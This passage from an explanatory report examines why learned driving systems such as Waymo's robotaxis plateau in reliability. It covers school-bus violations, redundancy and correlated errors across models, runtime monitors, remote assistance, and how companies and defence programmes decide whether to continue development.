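The fix may have prevented some violations even though most came after it, because the cars had more time and drove more miles afterwards. Suppose the earlier incidents come from the three school months before 17 November and the later ones from the rest of that school year. Allowing for holidays and fleet growth, the cars would have met roughly 2.6 times as many stopped buses after the fix as before it. A fix that removed 60% of violations would then leave slightly more than half of the total after the fix, while one that removed 90% would leave only about a fifth. On these assumptions,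 the fix removed at most about 60% of violations.

Waymo's reply makes the November fix look worse. If the violations did stop in March, the later incidents happened in little more than three months, and the same arithmetic gives a fix effectiveness of about a quarter at most. But NHTSA may have heard about a larger share of incidents once the case was in the news, which would make the fix look less effective than it was.

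Austin had counted 19 incidents by 24 November and only five more by mid-January, which also suggests that the fix partly worked. Most of the incidents that NHTSA places after the fix must therefore have happened later or in other cities.

The absence of citations since March is decent evidence that some later change worked. Bot Mutiny found eight citations from the Austin district in NHTSA's summary. If violations had continued at the old rate, a few more citations would almost certainly have followed over the next several school months. But there were only eight citations for 24 violations, so a city can record violations without citing each one. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim.

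### Closed freeways and police signals

In April and May 2026, Waymos in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area had a similar failure on freeways, driving past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes the June recall of nearly 3,900 cars and the temporary limits on where they could drive.

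Waymo's driverless cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

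On 30 November, Rivers reported two Waymo recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. Waymo had solved one problem before it filed the notices and was still working on the other. It currently keeps the cars off freeways to prevent them from entering closed lanes. Safety standards call this narrowing the operational design domain. It prevents the failure without teaching the car to recognise a closed lane.

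Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Those incidents are outside its comparison with human drivers, which covers only surface streets, so the 82% figure does not measure how safely the cars drive on freeways.

### Why the repairs may have failed

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning is why retraining did not fix the school-bus problem. This approach produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering at the start. But if the network learns the wrong behaviour, engineers have no separate rule or module to correct, and have to work out which new examples would change it.

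The idea is plausible, and it fits the older objection by Salay and colleagues that such a network has no small parts to inspect. But Koopman presents it as speculation and says the question is still open. Testing it would require comparing repairs in end-to-end systems with repairs of similar faults in modular systems. Public accounts of the school-bus case do not identify which part of Waymo's software was at fault, so they cannot settle the question.

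They are also consistent with simpler explanations. On 12 January, the car stopped correctly and a person then gave it the wrong answer, so more training on pictures of buses would probably not have prevented that violation. Several failure modes with separate causes may lead a car to pass a stopped bus, even though they look like one fault from the pavement. Fixing one would reduce the violations without ending them, which is roughly what happened in Austin.

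The car-park tests may also have differed too much from real roads. In four hours with seven school buses, Waymo could study the lights and stop arms closely, but it got little practice with oncoming lanes or with other drivers who ignore the bus.

Koopman's examples suggest that the task is harder than it appears, because the same object can require opposite behaviour in different situations. A stop sign on a school bus means "wait" when it is extended and nothing when it is folded back. A worker's hand-held sign means "stop" until the worker turns it round. A car may recognise every object in such a scene and still do the wrong thing. Closed lanes and police hand signals pose the same problem, since the car must follow temporary instructions over the ordinary rules of the road.

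### How both records can be true

The crash record doesn't capture the repeated violations. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's page on the recall query, and a count of injury crashes leaves out any pass without a collision, even a dangerous one.

If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, the 30 violations that Austin and Atlanta recorded would lead to 0.03 injuries on average, while Waymo's figures imply about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Fixing the fault completely would not visibly change the 82%, and leaving it unfixed would not do so until the fleet had passed a great many more buses. Common events such as collisions at intersections dominate the average, and the cars are very good at avoiding those.

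The violations still matter. Parents may reasonably refuse to accept a new danger to children at bus stops in exchange for fewer collisions elsewhere, and Koopman and Widen would forbid this kind of trade with a separate constraint. The violations should also concern engineers, because the fault took months to repair even though the cars meet stopped buses often enough for it to appear within weeks. Rarer faults of the same kind would give the company far fewer examples to learn from.

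Fleet totals are the best evidence about harm, but they hide differences between software versions. Waymo drove about two thirds of its miles in the year to June 2026, and it pools all versions because smaller groups would give less certain results. At the end of 2025, it was driving over 4 million miles a week. If a faulty release had doubled the injury rate for one week, it would have added about three crashes to a total of 183, too few to detect in the figures. Crashes involving cyclists or children are rarer still. A January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, counts as one event in the totals.

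Individual reports can show the chain of events behind an incident, which crash rates cannot. The safety board's account of 12 January, for example, includes the question the car sent and the answer it received. But the number of reports depends on how closely a city monitors its traffic. Austin has a camera on every bus, and a city without them might record no violations. Comparing Waymo's 24 violations with the 7,000 by all drivers also does not show whether Waymo is better or worse than people, because its cars make up only a small share of the traffic.

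California's disengagement reports give a disengagement rate, but it depends partly on how cautious the safety driver is and how difficult the route is. The rate also excludes errors that nobody notices at the time. If a car wrongly passes a school bus with full confidence and the safety driver does not intervene, there is no disengagement to report.

Waymo could settle the school-bus question by estimating, for each software version, the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which its car failed to wait. It could do this by searching its driving logs for all such encounters, including the many in which the car behaved correctly. NHTSA can use its query to ask for the estimate.

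## Building a dependable system from an undependable component

Engineers who can't make a part reliable enough can still design the system so that the part's failures rarely hurt anyone. *Safety*, a chapter of an online textbook on software that contains machine learning, gives an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas as the pressure rises can prevent the explosion even if the walls are thin. The chapter recommends assuming that every learned model will eventually make mistakes, and looking for a safeguard like the valve.

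### Redundancy and common causes

Two independent brake channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses fail together once in a million. If 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a fault in a shared power supply or specification, the joint rate is much higher. In a million uses, each channel fails 1,000 times, and 50 of those failures stop both. Coincidental failures add about one more, so the channels fail together about 51 times in a million uses, roughly fifty times the rate for independent channels.

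A third channel with the same weakness would not prevent any of the 50 common-cause failures, and halving every channel's failure rate would only halve them. At this point, engineers gain more from removing shared causes, for example by giving each channel its own power supply and a different kind of sensor.

Redundancy also affects false alarms. If either channel can apply the brakes, the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes without cause about twice as often. If both must agree, it brakes without cause less often but misses more pedestrians, as happened when the SMIRK team gave a second network a veto.

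### Splitting an ASIL requirement

ISO 26262 lets a team divide a strict safety requirement between redundant parts, which is called ASIL decomposition. If the parts are sufficiently independent and each can achieve the safety goal alone, the team may develop them to lower ASILs than the original requirement. According to documentation from the software company No Magic, ASIL D can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus quality management. If quality management counts as 0 and A through D count as 1 through 4, each of these splits adds up to the original 4.

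For pedestrian braking, assigning ASIL D to a conventional radar brake and leaving the neural network under quality management avoids applying the strictest software methods to the network, where they fit worst. But the radar brake must then achieve the whole safety goal without the network, and a radar brake that could do so would make the network almost unnecessary for safety. Splitting ASIL D evenly into two ASIL B requirements lowers the requirement on the radar brake, but the network must then satisfy ASIL B.

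*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that decomposed parts each keep the original ASIL if they are not independent enough. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found no way other than decomposition to lower a learned component's ASIL after the hazard analysis. It recommends that redundant components use different models, training data and development teams. Separate teams may not be enough. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* cites evidence that teams working independently on the same software tend to make the same errors.

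The procedure also doesn't use failure rates. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, stresses that the procedure deals with systematic failures and is not meant to relax the grades for random hardware faults. A team that has split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements knows how carefully to develop each part, but still has to find out how often both parts fail together.

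### How often different models make the same mistake

Most measurements of shared errors come from language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give one third. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. This suggests that redundancy may become less useful as models improve.

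Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two components err together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If failures of the two brake channels had a correlation of only 0.05, both channels would fail together about 5 times in 100,000 uses, the same rate as with the shared causes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on true and false claims and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At a correlation of 0.26, the brake channels would fail together about 2.6 times in 10,000 uses, so adding the second channel would cut failures less than fourfold, compared with a thousandfold if the channels failed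 independently. The comparison is rough, because the language models erred far more often than once in 1,000, and rarer errors may be more or less correlated.

Pairing models from different families hardly reduced shared errors. Both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time in cross-family pairs and 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs, but a second method of extracting the models' verdicts gave cross-family pairs the slightly higher rate. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An engineer choosing a second model should therefore measure its error rate and how often its errors overlap with the first model's, since choosing a different manufacturer is little guarantee of fewer shared errors.

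Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more similar models could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with an expected total of fewer than one if their errors had been independent. Kohli attributes only a small part of the panel's shortfall to the difficulty of the questions, though some were debatable even for people.

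*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) ran a similar vote among 15 models. When several of them answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was often wrong.

| Test | Models | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set of sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
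| Kohli, second set of sentence pairs | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The table slightly understates the value of voting, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results. A buyer who has to choose in advance might pick a worse one. Choosing the panel carefully also helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models whose answers to unrelated prompts differed most in structure. Under majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random groups of similar ability.

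Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) points out that a vote among the models' answers cannot produce the right answer when all of them are wrong. All 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would make every model appear wrong at once. Still, a team that needs the joint failure rate of three channels should count triple failures rather than infer them from pairs.

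Perception models benefit more from variety, though the evidence comes from a driving simulator. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) started with one detector, which was wrong on 19.4% of objects. After four detectors of other designs were added, all five were wrong together on only 4.4%. Giving the first detector five camera views instead reduced the share to 9.7%. Pairs of detectors from the same design family generally shared more errors than pairs with different designs.

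Reaching 4.4% would require a perfect way of combining the detectors, and real voting rules did much worse. A majority vote of all five had a mean average precision of 0.559, below the best single detector's 0.588. The experiment used only cameras. Adding radar might help more, because low sun doesn't dazzle it.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers can check the proposals of a car's learned planner instead of duplicating the planner. A runtime monitor tests each proposed movement against a safety limit, and if the car is about to cross that limit, a simple fallback controller takes over and brakes. Unlike the planner, the monitor and controller can be short programs that engineers specify and verify by conventional methods.

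Take a monitor that makes sure the car can always stop before the object ahead. If the car travels at speed v, its brakes respond after t seconds and then slow it by a metres per second every second, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is about 23 metres. The monitor has to intervene before the gap to a stationary object shrinks to that distance.

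The monitor needs to detect objects and measure their distance and movement, the car's speed and the road's grip. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the stopping distance is 39 metres, so a monitor that assumes a dry road would brake 16 metres too late. Giving the monitor the planner's list of objects is a worse mistake, because if the network that produces the list misses a pedestrian, both the planner and the monitor will treat the road as clear. A separate radar or laser sensor that reports any solid object, without classifying it, removes this common cause of failure, but the monitor will probably also brake for some harmless debris.

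The monitor can have a much easier target than the whole car. If the planner makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 hours and the system may fail at most once in 100 million hours, the monitor and fallback together may fail at most once in 100,000 interventions. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 300,000 interventions without a failure. But waiting for 300,000 real planner errors would take 300 million hours, as long as testing the whole system. Staging errors in a simulator is far quicker, but the result then depends on how closely the staged errors resemble the real ones.

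A distance monitor suits dangers that can be defined physically, such as an imminent collision. It would not have prevented most of Waymo's illegal school-bus passes, because a car can break the law on passing school buses without being about to hit anything. A monitor that enforced this law would have to recognise a school bus and its extended stop arm, so it would need the same difficult perception as the planner.

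The fallback also needs a safe state it can reach. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that ISO 26262 was written mainly for functions that become safe when they switch off. When a lane-keeping aid shuts down, the driver steers, but a driverless car on a freeway has to keep steering until it reaches a safe stopping place. To do that, it needs working sensors, a map or view of the shoulder, and a way to track the traffic beside it. As the fallback has to handle more situations, it becomes more like a second driving system and harder to verify.

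### Abstention and unfamiliar inputs

A learned component can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. If it errs on 3% of inputs and a detector catches 99% of the errors, the component still gives a wrong answer on 3 inputs in 10,000. At ten images a second, that is about 11 an hour. The detector also rejects some correct answers. If it rejects 5% of them, the component withholds about 2,800 answers an hour in total, and the rest of the system has to work without them.

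Deciding when to abstain requires a useful measure of confidence. A component is calibrated if 99% of the answers to which it assigns 99% confidence are right. Engineers can calibrate a classifier after training by comparing its confidence with its results on fresh examples and fitting a simple correction. Platt scaling, a common method for yes-or-no answers, needs little data because its correction has only two adjustable numbers. The National Academies point out that some corrections can continue while a car is driving, because the car can check within seconds whether it predicted another driver's path correctly.

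Good calibration doesn't guarantee that abstention will work. A component that is right on 97% of images and assigns 97% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the 3% it gets wrong. Many language-model agents have a similar weakness. Calibration is also averaged over conditions, so a component can be overconfident at night and underconfident by day while its average confidence still matches its overall accuracy.

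Another method, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. That probability holds only if the new images resemble those used for calibration. If the set for a distant shape contains both "pedestrian" and "post", the car can slow down until it gets a better view. The National Academies recommend this kind of caution, including using brighter headlights and staying well away from unfamiliar objects that might move.

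Unfamiliar inputs are therefore a separate problem, and the National Academies explain why no detector finds them all. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task. Suppose every vehicle in the training set has an engine, and length and height are enough to tell cars from lorries. A horse-drawn carriage the size of a car may then produce nearly the same internal values as a car, so a detector that looks for unusual values will miss it. More varied training data makes this less likely, but nobody can list every way a new object might differ.

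Testing before release can't establish how reliably the detector will flag unfamiliar objects on the road. Engineers can keep some kinds of object out of the training data and measure how many the detector flags, but the result predicts its performance on the road only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones it later encounters.

### Restricting the operational design domain

A company can prevent some failures by not driving in conditions where they are common. If heavy rain makes up 2% of driving hours and causes 30% of failures, staying off the road in heavy rain lowers the failure rate per hour by about 29%. It doesn't prevent failures in other weather, which include most of the heavy tail of rare, unexpected failures if weather has little to do with them.

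The benefit also depends on the car recognising when it has left the permitted conditions. If it fails to notice one heavy shower in ten, roughly a tenth of the rain-related failures will remain. Satellite positioning makes location fairly easy to check, but detecting fog and rain may require a camera and a learned component that makes its own mistakes. The National Academies suggest training a boundary detector on many examples from just outside the permitted conditions, then setting it to catch nearly every departure at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

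People can sometimes decide in advance to stop a system. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). On 23 November, it stopped all service in the city from 4 a.m. because of approaching storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). The later pause meant that no car had to recognise a flooded street by itself, but passengers lost the service even on streets that stayed dry.

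KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo linked its withdrawal from freeways to construction zones on Highway 101. A ban on construction zones alone would be more precise and exclude far less road, but to obey it a car would have to recognise those zones, which is the ability that had failed, whereas it can identify a freeway from a map.

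### Remote assistance

When a robotaxi can't resolve a situation, it can send a request to a person who views its sensor data from elsewhere. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without such help, except within very narrow limits. He sets four conditions for it to be safe:

1. The car has to recognise that it needs help.
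2. The assistant has to understand the scene, including relevant events before the request.
3. The assistant needs enough time and control over the car to resolve the problem.
4. Dangerous mistakes by assistants have to be rare enough, because the car often can't correct them.

The first condition fails when a car misreads a scene with high confidence, because it sends no request. The second and third take time. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene. In 20 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 280 metres, so remote help suits a car that has already stopped much better than one about to crash. Company policy may also forbid staff to move a car remotely, in which case an assistant who understands the problem may still be unable to solve it.

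Operators and Koopman disagree about how much safety depends on the assistants. According to Koopman, the companies' chief executives insist that assistants only give optional advice, as in "phone a friend". He replies that they make safety-critical decisions, such as whether a traffic light is red. If an assistant gives the wrong colour, the car can't be expected to discover the mistake before it enters the junction. The assistant's wrong answer in the school-bus incident of 12 January 2026 supports his argument, but one incident can't show how often assistants make such mistakes or how many crashes they prevent.

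Hundreds of Waymos stalled and blocked traffic across San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, an article based partly on an interview with Koopman. He says that cars with the same software all react alike to a dark traffic light, so one unexpected event becomes a common-cause failure of the fleet. Even if 98% of 1,000 cars cope, 20 are stuck in the road during an emergency.

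Such an event also overwhelms the people who are supposed to help. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs one minute of assistance every two hours, about eight assistants are busy on average, so a team of 15 seems ample. But if the traffic lights go out and 500 cars request help at once, the same team needs 33 minutes to answer them all, even if no request takes longer than usual. By then, the first cars helped may need help again at another dark junction.

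In other surges, remote staff can do little. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymos ran out of charge in holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked San Francisco traffic for hours. An assistant can't recharge a battery remotely. Koopman wants companies to plan staffing for power cuts, hurricanes and earthquakes, and proposes a full rehearsal in San Francisco. Airports already hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years to keep their federal certification. A rehearsal could reveal missing staff and wrong telephone numbers, which a simulation might leave out.

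### Whether the ceiling rises or moves

None of these measures changes the method ceiling of the learned component, but they can raise the reliability of the system well above it. How far depends on how the safeguards are connected. Remote assistance works only if every step succeeds, so the weakest step limits how often it works. If each of Koopman's four conditions holds in 99% of difficult scenes, independently of the others, assistance works in about 96%. If one holds in only 80%, assistance can work in at most 80%, however reliable the others are.

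When safeguards back each other up, only one of them has to catch an error. Four independent safeguards that each catch 90% of dangerous errors together let through one in 10,000, and adding a fifth that catches half would halve that rate. Errors that all the safeguards miss limit how dependable the system can be. If 2% of dangerous errors escape all four for the same reason, the system lets through at least 2%, which is 200 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

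These safeguards are most likely to fail together because the car misperceives its surroundings with confidence. Abstention, novelty detection, requests for help and any domain boundary that the car has to recognise through its cameras all depend on the car detecting its own difficulty. Adding all four may therefore provide much less protection than it appears to. A distance monitor with its own radar and a manager who cancels the service before a storm do not depend on that ability, so they add more protection to a system that already has the other four.

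A layered system may be far safer than its learned component long before anyone can demonstrate how much safer it is. A team can test each safeguard separately at moderate failure rates, but it can multiply the results only if the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that even a year of testing can miss dependence between failures in redundant software.

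## Planning for the case in which reliability stops improving

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in a city's quiet suburbs and wants to serve the centre too, where its cars still fail ten times as often as its target allows. The last three software updates have not measurably lowered the failure rate. More work of the same kind might reach the target next year or might never reach it, and the company has to set next year's budget even though trend tests and fitted curves usually can't distinguish the two cases.

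### Six courses

| Course | Condition that favours it |
|---|---|
| Continue as before | Recent failures are mostly of kinds that repairs can reach, and the likely gain is worth the cost |
| Narrow the use | Failures cluster in conditions that the system can recognise and customers can do without |
| Keep a human in charge | Checking the work is much quicker than doing it, and there is time to correct a mistake |
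| Add independent safeguards | Something that doesn't share the component's weaknesses can catch its dangerous errors |
| Change the method | Errors persist despite better data, and another method does better on those same errors |
| Withdraw | Even the restricted service does more harm than good, or can't cover its costs |

A company can combine these courses. Narrowing the system's use is quick and easy to reverse, so it makes sense as a first step while engineers find out why reliability has stopped improving.

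To decide whether to continue, the company needs to estimate its chance of success. The National Research Council recommends looking at how much similar systems improved during development. It wants the US Department of Defense to record the reliability of every major system at five stages, from the first design to the end of operational testing, so that managers can recognise a hopeless programme early. Nobody has published such records for learned components, so a robotaxi company depends mostly on its own failure record. Sorting recent failures into new, known and already repaired kinds can show whether more of the same work is likely to help.

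Keeping a human in charge works well for some tasks and badly for others. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish automation, where an agent acts alone, from augmentation, where a person reviews what it produces, and they accept lower reliability for augmentation. Suppose a report takes a person 30 minutes to write. If an agent drafts it, a reviewer needs five minutes to check it, and one draft in ten has to be rewritten from scratch, each report takes an average of eight minutes of human time. If checking takes 25 minutes, the average is 28 minutes and the agent saves only two. Supervising a self-driving car takes as long as driving it, so a car that needs supervision makes the trip easier but doesn't save the driver any time.

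Remote assistance avoids this problem only if one person can look after many cars. Koopman therefore asks whether companies can make a profit with the number of assistants they need, as well as whether the assistance is safe. With one assistant for every three cars, a company still employs a third as many people as a taxi firm with a driver in every car.

Changing the method is the most uncertain of the six courses because much of the technology a safety engineer would want does not exist yet. The National Academies call for learning algorithms that cope when conditions change, practical ways to stop a network from relying on accidental correlations, and test collections that weight each scenario by the harm it could cause. Mathematical verification of networks has progressed, but researchers mostly demonstrate it on small image collections, and their committee puts it orders of magnitude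 behind the perception models now in use. A company that changes its method also loses much of its evidence about the old one. It can limit the risk by first running the new method on recordings of its past failures.

### A worked example

Suppose the restricted service is worth 30 to the company, a full service would be worth 100, and another round of development costs 14. If the round fails, the company falls back to the restricted service. With a chance of success p, continuing is worth more than stopping when

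100p + 30(1 − p) − 14 > 30

The company is paying 14 for a chance to gain 70, so it should continue only if p is above 14/70, or 20%.

That threshold holds only if the restricted service survives a failed attempt. If the company would lose its permit after a serious crash during the expansion, failure leaves it with nothing, and the condition becomes 100p − 14 > 30. The chance of success then has to exceed 44%.

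Delay matters too, even if the technology is just as likely to work in the end. If the extra 70 arrives ten years late and the company discounts future income at 10% a year, it is worth only 27 today, and the break-even chance rises to 52%.

A review halfway through lowers the chance of success at which the programme is worth starting. Suppose the company spends 7, tests the result against an interim target, and spends the other 7 only if the system passes. A programme that would succeed passes 90% of the time, and one that would fail passes 20% of the time. If the company starts with a 15% chance of success, a pass raises that to 44% and a fail lowers it to about 2%. The second payment is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 10%, so the company should pay after a pass and stop after a fail. With this review, the plan breaks even at a starting chance of about 14% rather than 20%.

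The calculation becomes dangerous when a company repeats it without updating the estimated chance of success. A manager who estimates a 25% chance before every round will approve every round, and after five failures will have spent 70, as much as the full service would have added. Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning about development processes suggests a correction. If the manager starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, the chance that the next round succeeds after n failures is 1/(n + 2), which is 25% after two failures, 20% after three and 17% after four. The company should be indifferent after three failed rounds and stop after four. Waiting for a better moment won't help, because each further failure lowers the estimate.

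The manager of a real programme has more information than this, and a new kind of sensor or model could justify another attempt after four failures. But a manager who makes that case should be able to say what has changed.

### Harm to outsiders

The company's calculation leaves out costs to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Suppose another round of development puts more test cars on busy streets, and the crashes and blocked roads cost other people 7 that the company doesn't have to pay. The total cost of the round then rises from 14 to 21, and the break-even chance rises from 20% to 30%. If the full service would also cost other people 10 that the company doesn't pay, the gain from success falls from 70 to 60 and the break-even chance rises to 35%.

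A company that puts its chances at 25% would expect to gain 3.5 by continuing, while other people would expect to lose 9.5. Legal liability closes part of this gap by making the company pay for injuries. It does much less about a late ambulance, because the delay is hard to trace to one stopped car.

Koopman and Widen describe several harms that are easy to overlook. Robotaxis have stranded themselves in groups, in one case reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile network. They may also draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are far safer than human-driven cars, so total deaths could rise even if robotaxis were as safe as human drivers. Totals can also hide who is harmed. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with some of the city's heaviest demand for emergency services.

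Outsiders can also gain. If the full service replaced dangerous human drivers and so saved other road users a net 35, success would be worth 105 to everyone combined, and society's threshold would again be 20% (21/105). Waymo's injury record makes such a benefit plausible for a company whose cars perform as well, but a company far below its target can't cite that record as evidence for its own cars.

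### How defence programmes plan for a shortfall

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), the handbook that contains the growth-potential formula, begins with a planned curve of the reliability that a system should reach at each stage. Test phases alternate with corrective action periods, when engineers install the repairs they postponed during testing. The schedule has to leave enough calendar time for these periods. Postponing repairs also gives the team less opportunity to notice that a repair didn't work or caused a new fault.

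Each phase has an exit criterion, a level of reliability that the system must exceed before it enters the next phase. If the system falls short, managers can change the schedule, test more, pay for more development, move staff and money, or stop the programme until it meets its interim goals. They can also reconsider whether the original requirement was valid.

The handbook allows managers to discard the old curve and start a new one only if the new tests are different enough to expose a new set of failure modes, or if the engineering work has changed so much that it amounts to a new programme. Without this limit, a manager could hide a stall by starting a new curve from the system's current reliability.

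*Reliability Growth Example 3.0*, from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), describes a system that must average 17 hours between failures before full production. The programme aims to show 20 hours in an earlier trial with users. The team plans to repair the causes of at least 80% of the initial failure rate, with repairs that are 70% effective on average. If the team addresses exactly 80%, the repairs would remove 56% of the failures and multiply the average time between them by about 2.3. A prototype that starts at eight hours could therefore reach only about 18, short of the 20-hour target, and managers could calculate this before paying for any tests.

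Interim tests are often short, so a good system can fail one by chance. Suppose the interim target is 100 hours between failures and the test lasts 500 hours. A system exactly on target will have five failures on average. If the test rejects systems with nine or more failures, it will wrongly reject this one about 7% of the time, and it will still pass a system only half as reliable one time in three. A test of 2,000 hours that rejects systems with 28 or more failures will reject the on-target system about 5% of the time and pass the less reliable one only about 2% of the time. The National Research Council wants thresholds to include an allowance for small samples, and a company that can't run the longer test should at least know how often the shorter one will give the wrong result.

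Official advice differs on how strict these gates should be. According to DOT&E's *Reliability Growth Guidance 3.0*, programmes that miss their criteria should revise their growth strategy to match the system's present reliability, and growth can continue after full production and delivery where necessary. The National Research Council wants managers to enforce "go/no-go" gates strictly, with exceptions only for a compelling reason. It would also require a formal review of the effect on missions and lifetime costs before any system with deficient reliability reaches the troops.

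For a learned component, the stricter approach makes more sense before release than after. Before release, a delay mainly costs money. Once cars are on the road, their failures are the most useful evidence for further repairs, and a company that stops operating them completely loses that evidence. It can keep some of that evidence by restricting the fleet to streets where the cars already meet the target.

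### How often programmes miss

The Pentagon has not always followed these procedures. The National Research Council reports that half of the 52 major systems the Pentagon's testers evaluated between 2006 and 2011 failed to meet their reliability thresholds. None was cancelled, and all went into full production.

Other counts vary widely. Of 170 systems since 1985, 30% had not demonstrated the required reliability. In fiscal year 2011, 9 of 15 fell short. Only a third of the Army's largest systems met their requirements in operational tests between 1997 and 2006. Across all the services, the share of operational tests that met requirements fell from 41% in the late 1980s to 20% in the late 1990s. These figures cover different systems and periods and probably use different definitions, so they don't give a single failure rate for programmes. They suggest, however, that a manager who puts the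 chance of success at 90% needs specific reasons.

Fielding a system that has missed its threshold can be reasonable. The testers judged 30% of the 52 systems unsuitable for use, so at least about ten must have missed the threshold and still been suitable. A radio that breaks down twice as often as planned may be much better than no radio. But fixing a system later can be expensive. After seven years of production, the Air Force needed an unplanned $400 million to fix quality problems in the F-22A fighter and bring it up to its basic reliability requirement.

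The incentives favoured carrying on. The government commits to large purchases before anyone knows how reliable the system is, so it bears most of the risk, whereas a commercial manufacturer pays for poor reliability through warranties and lost sales. Some officials treated unreliability as a problem that spare parts could solve. Contractors who budgeted honestly for reliability work looked slower and more expensive than competitors who just promised a good result.

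A robotaxi company loses sales when its cars fail, which should make it more careful than a defence contractor. But it has a similar weakness if investors have paid for a whole-city service and its managers have promised one by a certain date.

### Argo AI, Apple and Cruise

Three well-known driverless-car programmes closed between 2022 and 2024. The public record does not support treating any of these closures as evidence that the technology had reached its limit, though people sometimes do.

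Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI in 2017 and, according to Just Auto, expected to bring Level 4 cars broadly to market by 2021. A Level 4 car drives without a human ready to take over, but only within a limited domain. Ford closed Argo in October 2022, and its partner Volkswagen also withdrew. Doug Field, Ford's head of technology, told reporters that a robotaxi for dense city streets was "harder than putting a man on the moon" (Fortune, 2022).

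Ford's main stated reason for disbanding Argo AI, its autonomous vehicle unit, was financial. Its finance chief, John Lawler, said profitability was "a long way out", given the investment required (CBS News, *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*). On its earnings call, Ford cited an estimate that the industry had invested over $100 billion in Level 4 without anyone finding a profitable business model at scale (MarketBeat, *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*). Ford moved its effort to driver assistance. None of these statements includes a failure rate, so they can't show whether Argo's cars had stopped improving. The decision makes sense even if the cars were still improving, because a ten-year wait alone can raise the break-even chance above 50%.

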